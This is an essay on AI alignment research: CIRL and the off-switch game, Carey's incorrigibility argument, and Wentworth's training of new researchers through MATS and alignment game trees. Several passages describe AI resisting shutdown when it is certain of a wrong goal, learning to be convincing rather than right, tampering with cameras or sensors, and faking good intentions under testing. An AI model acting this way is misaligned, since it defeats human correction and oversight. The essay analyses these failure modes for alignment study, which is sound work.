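Too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, because no alternative would have earned more. Researchers can exclude the zero reward by preferring rewards that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, but that only helps if the person was acting rationally.

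Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption of rationality in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p, the process that turns goals into actions, so that behaviour = p(R). An observer sees only the behaviour, and so can't tell whether someone who loses at chess wanted to win and played badly or wanted to lose and played well. More generally, a planner that maximises R behaves like one that minimises −R. A planner that ignores rewards and simply produces the observed actions also fits, with R set to zero. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any other, so choosing the simplest explanation can't be relied on to find the true one.

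Learning what people value is still possible despite this result. People infer one another's goals quite well because they already assume a great deal about how humans think and where they make mistakes. A machine would need similar assumptions from a source other than the behaviour itself, and if those assumptions were wrong, observing more behaviour would not correct them.

### The off-switch, worked through

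*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, treats learning from human behaviour as a two-player game. The human and the machine receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these as the human acts. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and the human a reason to teach instead of just doing the task. Ten years later, Dragan co-wrote Google's account of the shortcut penalty.

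The attraction of CIRL is clearest when a machine has to decide whether to let a person switch it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10, while being switched off is worth 0.

- If it acts without asking, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.
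- If the human errs with probability e in either direction, it expects 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring stops being better when 6 − 10e = 2, at e = 0.4, which is also the machine's chance of being wrong if it acts. This holds for any probability p above one half that the action is good, because acting alone is worth 20p − 10, deferring is worth 10p − 10e, and the two are equal at e = 1 − p. Deferring is therefore better only while the human is less likely to make a mistake than the machine is. For example, a machine that is 99% sure the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a human who errs more than 1% of the time.

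This is a problem when the machine's confidence is unjustified. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argues that programmers may get the machine's starting beliefs or its set of possible rewards wrong. If the true goal is missing from that set, the machine can become certain of a false one. It will then treat a person's attempt to switch it off as a mistake and may carry on. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component, so that it still works when the rest of the design is faulty, which is what Wentworth means by a robust plan.

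For years CIRL was also too hard to compute outside toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, showed that assistance games can work at a much larger scale. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the person wants. It predicts the person's next actions and plans under uncertainty about the goal, and it reduced the number of actions that human players needed. But every goal in this experiment was an arrangement of blocks, which the researchers could describe exactly. Nobody can yet describe the possible versions of what people value that exactly, so Carey's objection still stands.

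### Wentworth's own first idea

Wentworth presented his CIRL variant in *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), which begins with a guessing game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages: "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

Taken literally, "red" leaves Bob undecided between the triangle and the circle, and "not a pipe" tells him nothing. But Bob knows that Alice is trying to help him. If she had the circle, she would have said "round", so "red" must mean the triangle. Neither of the clearer messages fits the square, so "not a pipe" must mean that. Writing X for the object, "M" for the message and P₀ for Bob's literal guess, Wentworth expresses the second guess as

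P₁(X | "M") = (1/Z) × P("M" maximises P₀(X | "M") | X) × P₀(X | "M")

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For "red", the middle term is 0 if the object is the circle and 1 if it is the triangle. Repeating the calculation with P₁ in place of P₀ in that term changes nothing, so Bob's reasoning stops there.

Wentworth proposed that an AI should treat human instructions as evidence of what someone meant. It could even treat its own source code as a message, notice that the programmers had probably written something they did not intend, and do what they intended instead. By this account, a design that was only "close enough" at the start could correct itself, so people would not need to get everything right the first time.

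The scheme relies on an unrealistic model of Alice. A real person with a red circle might say "red" without thinking, and Bob would then be certain of the wrong answer, whereas a literal-minded Bob would still have given the circle a 50% chance. Wentworth noted that people do not reliably think through many levels of implication, and that the AI would need a realistic model of how they choose their words. He said the scheme solved "basically none of the core problems of alignment". He thought the biggest obstacle was that nobody knew how to make a machine's goal refer to human values, or to any abstract thing in the real world. A commenter called the idea "basically CIRL", and the reply agreed that most of what is hard in CIRL remained hard. The reply also conceded that an AI that can reinterpret everything, including its code, has no fixed assumptions to fall back on when it starts out too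 far from the truth.

### Unlikely to work, or certain to fail?

All these objections describe ways an idea might fail. The commenter moridinamael, who worried that researchers demand guarantees, added that perhaps no idea is guaranteed to work. The field could then end up with many half-developed ideas, each abandoned at its first known failure.

Wentworth partly answers this by distinguishing a robust plan from a guaranteed one. Carey's counterexample matters because it represents every case in which the programmers' model is wrong, and at least one such case is very likely. But somebody has to judge how far an example generalises. The problem-hiding argument against RLHF generalises widely in the Google run and less obviously elsewhere.

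Wentworth added that people often say "we just don't know" about an idea when they have plenty of evidence from similar cases. Such evidence is harder to present than a formal experiment, and he thinks people mistake that difficulty for uncertainty. The software executive analogy is evidence of this sort, and what later happened at Google fit it. But it is easy to choose an analogy to suit a conclusion, and Wentworth himself rejected the error-correction analogy that engineers offered under the Godzilla post.

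The alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied that reasoning correctly is hard even with experiments and very hard without them. He thought the field dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He said nobody had given him a clear, mechanistic reason why rewarding an AI for making you smile was bound to fail, rather than just a terrible idea that would probably fail.

Wentworth answered that in a preparadigmatic field nobody will prove that an idea works or that it fails, and that this matters little for decisions. If an idea looks unlikely to work, he argued, moving on has the highest expected value. That is reasonable advice for someone who has a better idea to move on to, but if every known approach is unlikely to work, even the best one is unlikely to. The advice also doesn't answer Pope's point, because the estimate that an idea is unlikely to work comes from the reasoning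 Pope distrusts. Suppose a reviewer gives an idea a 2% chance of working, but one time in ten such an estimate is wrong and the real chance is 30%. The idea's chance is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%, more than double the reviewer's figure. If a small experiment could show whether the reviewer is wrong, running it may be worth more than moving on.

Researchers can now run more of these experiments. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, as a way to test the qualitative arguments that still dominate the subject. But experiments can also mislead. In the discussion below Harms's essay, a commenter arguing Wentworth's side said that people who measure something easy as evidence about something hard are usually not measuring what they think they are. Harms had compared testing an AI to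 testing whether a student knows algebra by asking harder questions and having the teacher leave the room. The comparison works better for testing what a system can do than what it wants, because an AI can pass every test while faking good intentions, whereas a student who doesn't understand algebra will eventually get answers wrong.

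## How long newcomers take, and whether training can shorten it

If nobody can prove that an idea will fail, newcomers have to learn to judge ideas for themselves. Wentworth's impression, "based on very limited data", is that most of them take about five years to get from their first Bad Idea to plausibly useful work. He calls this the Path of Alignment Maturity.

Wentworth thinks people move faster when they look for problems in their own plans, alone or in a group whose members argue with one another. Having a second or third idea helps, because it makes the first easier to give up. Knowing about hard problems close to alignment also helps. He noticed that philosophers make unusually fast progress, and he thinks his own five years on problems about agency (how to describe systems that pursue goals) saved him three or four years. That is a net loss of a year or two, so he doesn't recommend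 it for speed alone. He also expects someone who has founded and worked at a few start-ups to progress faster than someone from a single big company, and both to progress faster than someone who has never left academia.

He thinks people progress more slowly if they spend their time on the technical details of one approach and rarely ask whether it is the right one. In 2022 he guessed that this was a bigger problem at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, than at DeepMind or the start-up Conjecture, where colleagues held more varied views about alignment.

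The five-year figure is hard to check. Anyone who had completed a five-year Path by September 2022 must have started by 2017, and people who gave up have no finishing time to count. The figure also depends on what Wentworth counts as useful, and he thinks that even Paul Christiano spent years on dead ends. Someone who valued more of the field's work would estimate a shorter Path. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022) estimates that getting near the frontier of alignment knowledge takes six months to a year. Both estimates could be right, since a person can know the literature and still propose a Bad Idea.

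### Three weeks of exercises

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth described his teaching in summer 2022. He taught about a dozen participants in the three-month MATS programme and spent three weeks of it on training. The programme had 31 participants and seven mentors that summer, according to MATS's *Dane Sherburn*, a profile of a former participant.

He put his participants in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helps the others explain their ideas and writes up the results. Few people have all three skills, and in a larger group somebody usually ends up just watching. Each member had to make sure their own part got done, but Wentworth encouraged everyone to try the other roles.

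In one exercise, a participant explained an argument while a partner kept asking for concrete examples. Wentworth reports that almost nobody pressed their partner hard enough. When the aim was to turn a vague intuition into mathematics, the partner also had to avoid suggesting ideas, because these could easily replace the participant's half-formed thought. In another exercise, participants considered what evidence for a claim people would already expect to see in everyday life. Wentworth's comparison of human feedback to a software executive's bonus scheme is an argument of this kind.

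Wentworth spent two days on an exercise called "train a shoulder John", and Eliezer Yudkowsky led a third day. A shoulder advisor is a mental model of another person, which people use to predict what that person would say about their plan. Wentworth gave participants intensive feedback so that they could learn to predict his objections. He found the exercise demanding and doubted that most groups should copy it, but he thought most of the other material could reach many more people.

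### A game tree, played through

About 15 people also wrote an Alignment Game Tree, a giant nested list in a shared document. They listed strategies, the ways each could fail, patches for the failures, and the ways the patches could fail. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, though many participants complained that it was unmanageable. Once a tree gets too big, the players look for problems that keep coming up in different parts of it.

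A short branch might start from one of the proposals on Wentworth's list, an AI that points out problems in another AI's plan:

1. The helper AI warns people about dangerous plans, and they reward the warnings they find convincing. It learns to be convincing, whether or not it is right.
2. People reward it instead for predicting how plans turn out, which they check with cameras. A plan that interferes with the cameras now appears to have turned out well.
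3. To avoid relying on the cameras, people look inside the AI for its own prediction of whether anyone gets hurt. They find thousands of internal variables and don't know which one stands for people getting hurt and which for the cameras showing it.
4. They search for the right variable using cases in which they know what happened. But the cameras were accurate in all those cases, so both variables fit equally well.

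The players are now stuck on ontology identification, the problem of finding how an AI's internal concepts correspond to ours. Other starting points can lead to the same problem. In one group's *Alignment Game Tree*, somebody suggests letting an AI develop its own sense of human values, and the reply is a question about how anyone would know that it had. Another suggestion is to define agency mathematically so that people can recognise a network's goals. The reply is that people may be unable to interpret the goals, or may mistake a bad goal for a good one.

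Some branches end differently. The same document discusses having groups of people supervise an AI slightly smarter than any one of them, then repeating the process with smarter AIs. The main worry is that the AI's values could drift slightly at each step without anyone noticing. Players may also find the same objection everywhere because it is the one they know best.

The exercise closely resembles builder/breaker, in which one side proposes a plan and the other describes how it fails. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski explains that failed plans still help because each rules out a range of possible plans.

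### Did the summer save three years?

Wentworth guessed that the programme saved the median participant about three years, because participants' project ideas seemed to him about as good as those of a typical person three years further along. He called this impression very tentative and subjective. The saving would be remarkable, since he said five years of work on neighbouring problems had saved him only slightly more.

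Wentworth had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the participants would have learned from a summer of reading and arguing without him. He also judged their ideas himself after teaching them to predict his objections, so they may just have learned to propose what he likes. He compared them with a typical person three years further along, whom he had to imagine or remember. He reported no follow-up, and wrote in *MATS Models* that he did not know whether the workshops taught the skills "in a lasting way at all".

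When a commenter asked for advice about a planned hub for newcomers in Berlin, Wentworth suggested tracking how often people change projects. He warned that this measure would become unreliable if people tried to score well on it. Most of his own trainees had changed projects several times, but he had encouraged them to, so the measure is a poor test of his teaching.

One of the trainees, Thomas Larsen, wrote most of *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* during the programme, with a co-author. It surveys the field's approaches and gives an opinion on each. Wentworth wanted newcomers to acquire this kind of broad view, though one good example is weak evidence about the median participant.

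In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, including the one in summer 2022. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were doing alignment research, either for an organisation or independently. But only 46% of alumni replied, so the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if nobody else was doing such work, to 90%, if everyone else was. MATS also asked whether the programme had sped up their publications. Only 10% said it had, by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These answers don't support Wentworth's guess, but they don't refute it either, because people can mature sooner without publishing sooner.

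MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. Respondents named better research or technical skills 32 times, more than any other single benefit, but they named a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. The surveys suggest that the programme helps people get alignment jobs, which it could do without improving their judgement about what to work on. Neither survey separates Wentworth's trainees from those of other mentors.

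### Learning the teacher's mistakes

Radford Neal, a commenter on Wentworth's post, imagined a newcomer suggesting one idea after another while a mentor explained why each would fail, until the newcomer eventually suggested something new. But the mentor might have been wrong about an earlier idea, and a newcomer used to accepting the mentor's verdicts would be unlikely to notice. Neal thought people could question such verdicts more easily when reading them in papers than when hearing them from a mentor.

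Wentworth answered that he does not teach this way. He gives his trainees little direct feedback on their ideas because he doesn't want them to defer to him, and he thinks people should do these exercises with their peers. He wants trainees to find the holes in their own plans. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said that peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship.

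Another commenter, GeneSmith, worried that errors in the field's conventional wisdom would be harder to discover for people who had already heard a plausible explanation for it. Researchers who learn on their own might still catch the errors, but GeneSmith expected the most talented students to compete for places on the fast track. Wentworth referred GeneSmith to his answer to Neal, and GeneSmith accepted it. The prediction about competition was sound, since about 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and about 120 received offers. Whether those admitted learn to repeat their mentors' errors depends on how each mentor teaches, and Wentworth could speak only for his own teaching.

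Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected to the shoulder advisors. He thought too many people had trained a "shoulder Eliezer" that pushed them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's basic concepts, and that this had probably harmed the field on average. Wentworth said he had chosen the exercise because it keeps a teacher's views separate from the participant's own. When he disagreed with one participant, the participant would reply that their model of him had said the same thing, and would keep disagreeing.

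That is fair evidence that the participant could resist his conclusions. But Kulveit was worried about concepts, and two people can divide up the problem the same way and still disagree about every plan. Wentworth acknowledged that his evidence was only "adjacent" to the point.

Nicholas Kross gives a first-hand account of the exercise. At a conference, someone played "shoulder John" with Kross, imitating Wentworth. That and a chance meeting with Yudkowsky helped turn Kross towards the key problems and away from their own proposals, which they came to see as topics rather than ideas. The exercise can evidently change minds even when Wentworth is not there. Neal's worry still applies, because someone imitating Wentworth can repeat a well-known objection but is less likely than Wentworth to notice that it doesn't fit.

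### Agreement on one subproblem

Wentworth says it is no coincidence that he, Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, started from very different places and all came to work on essentially the same subproblem, ontology identification. Christiano reached it within months of adopting builder/breaker. Wentworth hopes the game tree will lead newcomers to it without the wasted years, and he considers this kind of convergence a sign of maturity.

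The problem does seem hard to avoid. The short branch above failed because of it, and Wentworth saw a similar obstacle in his own first idea, which was that nobody knew how to make a machine's goal refer to human values. Agreement between people who reason from different assumptions is also some evidence that the problem is real. It is weaker evidence if they have read one another's work, and agreement among trainees adds very little, because Wentworth designed the exercise to lead them to problems like this one.

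Convergence could also make many researchers' work depend on a new shared assumption. Sharing a problem is less risky than sharing a solution, since people can try different approaches to it. But if ontology identification turns out not to be the bottleneck, all of that work will lose much of its value at once.

Foodforthought, the commenter who finds insiders' ideas too alike, wrote below the post in 2025 that insiders also share concepts, tools, analogies and even tastes, so they put vast effort into a tiny part of the possible ideas. In the commenter's view, outsiders lack experts' false beliefs but also their knowledge. The commenter therefore suggested pairing senior people from other disciplines with alignment experts, starting by inviting a few of these outsiders to workshops. At worst, an outsider would be bored and waste one workshop place for a few days.

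Foodforthought wrote that physics and philosophy are often good disciplines to recruit from, because people trained in them might look somewhere new. Wentworth praised philosophers in 2022 and later recommended physicists, but because he expects them to recognise the central problems sooner. A programme could find out which happens by recording what outsiders want to work on before anyone tells them what the central problems are.

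### Other ways to train newcomers

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed far more approaches and that the available mentoring focused on a few existing ones. The company therefore ran Refine, a three-month paid programme for people who might develop research agendas radically different from those of established researchers.

None of the five participants developed a radically new agenda. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the organiser, Adam Shimi, reports that two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different, one was still developing an idea, one had turned to helping the field grow, and one wanted more training first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people interested in alignment already used, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. With only five participants, all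 would fail about a third of the time even if each had a one-in-five chance of developing such an agenda.

Shimi wished he had started with exercises such as finding as many flaws as possible in people's models of alignment, which is close to what Wentworth recommends. Several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. But he had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because he thought it left the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation.

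*7 traps* tries to protect newcomers' originality by changing what they read. It advises them to write down their naive ideas before they have read everything, because other people's framings of a problem are hard to ignore afterwards, and to treat even the field's standard distinctions as models that may be unhelpful. It also recommends the game tree, but lists completing Wentworth's own study guide among the ways to spend too long on mathematics and computer science.

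A commenter replied that innovations in new fields have often come from people who had spent years getting a broad education. The commenter added that nobody has solved alignment, so the advice might only produce people who resemble the researchers the field already considers successful. The same problem applies to Wentworth's exercises, because without a solution to compare against, a teacher can only measure students' progress towards the teacher's own views.

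A newer experiment, the AFFINE seminar, brought thirty people to a château in Bohemia from April to May 2026 to think about the foundations of alignment. There were mentors and talks, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to show which topics they could explain to others. The organisers, who doubt that AI will handle such foundational work well, told participants that nobody would judge them on what they produced. The participants didn't believe this and kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Eventually the organisers told them that they were there to work on ambitious theory and shouldn't expect to make much progress in a month.

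A month after the seminar, participants rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. One month is too soon to judge long-term productivity, and the organisers said the numbers don't matter. The ratings show that people enjoyed the seminar and felt they had learned something, which many of Wentworth's trainees could also have said. Peer teaching reduces deference to any one mentor, but it doesn't prevent thirty people with the same starting point from converging on the same ideas.

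### From slow newcomers to easy problems

Wentworth was much gloomier by December 2024. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It*, he argued that most researchers were like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The first cause he gave was selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same time on debate between AIs and produces small but tangible results. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, so he stays in the field, even if his results don't bear on the hard problem.

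He also thought that individuals flinch away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, doesn't see where to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She comes up with reasons for this afterward, and if someone argues her out of one, she finds another.

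In 2022 Wentworth saw newcomers as immature but improving, and thought training could save them years. By 2024 he thought the field rewarded people for staying on easy problems, so more time in it would not necessarily help. In 2022 he had taken a change of project as a sign of progress. Alice changes because she understands the problem better, but the field loses her. He had also lost faith in training. He had tried it "to some extent" and now thought nothing could replace years of technical study, so he wanted to recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics PhD. This view is hard to reconcile with a summer of training that saved three years, unless the exercises only help people who already have the technical background.

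One reviewer of the essay thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible choice of problems people could make progress on, and said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, but a few people do good work anyway. Some language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that avoided the real problem of understanding, but scaling up those networks brought enormous progress. Wentworth accepted that most work is poor everywhere, but said that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI too, where even the GPT-3 paper attracted little attention at first. They came closest to agreeing about interpretability, which Wentworth thought might be on track to handle the core problems if the field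 had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.
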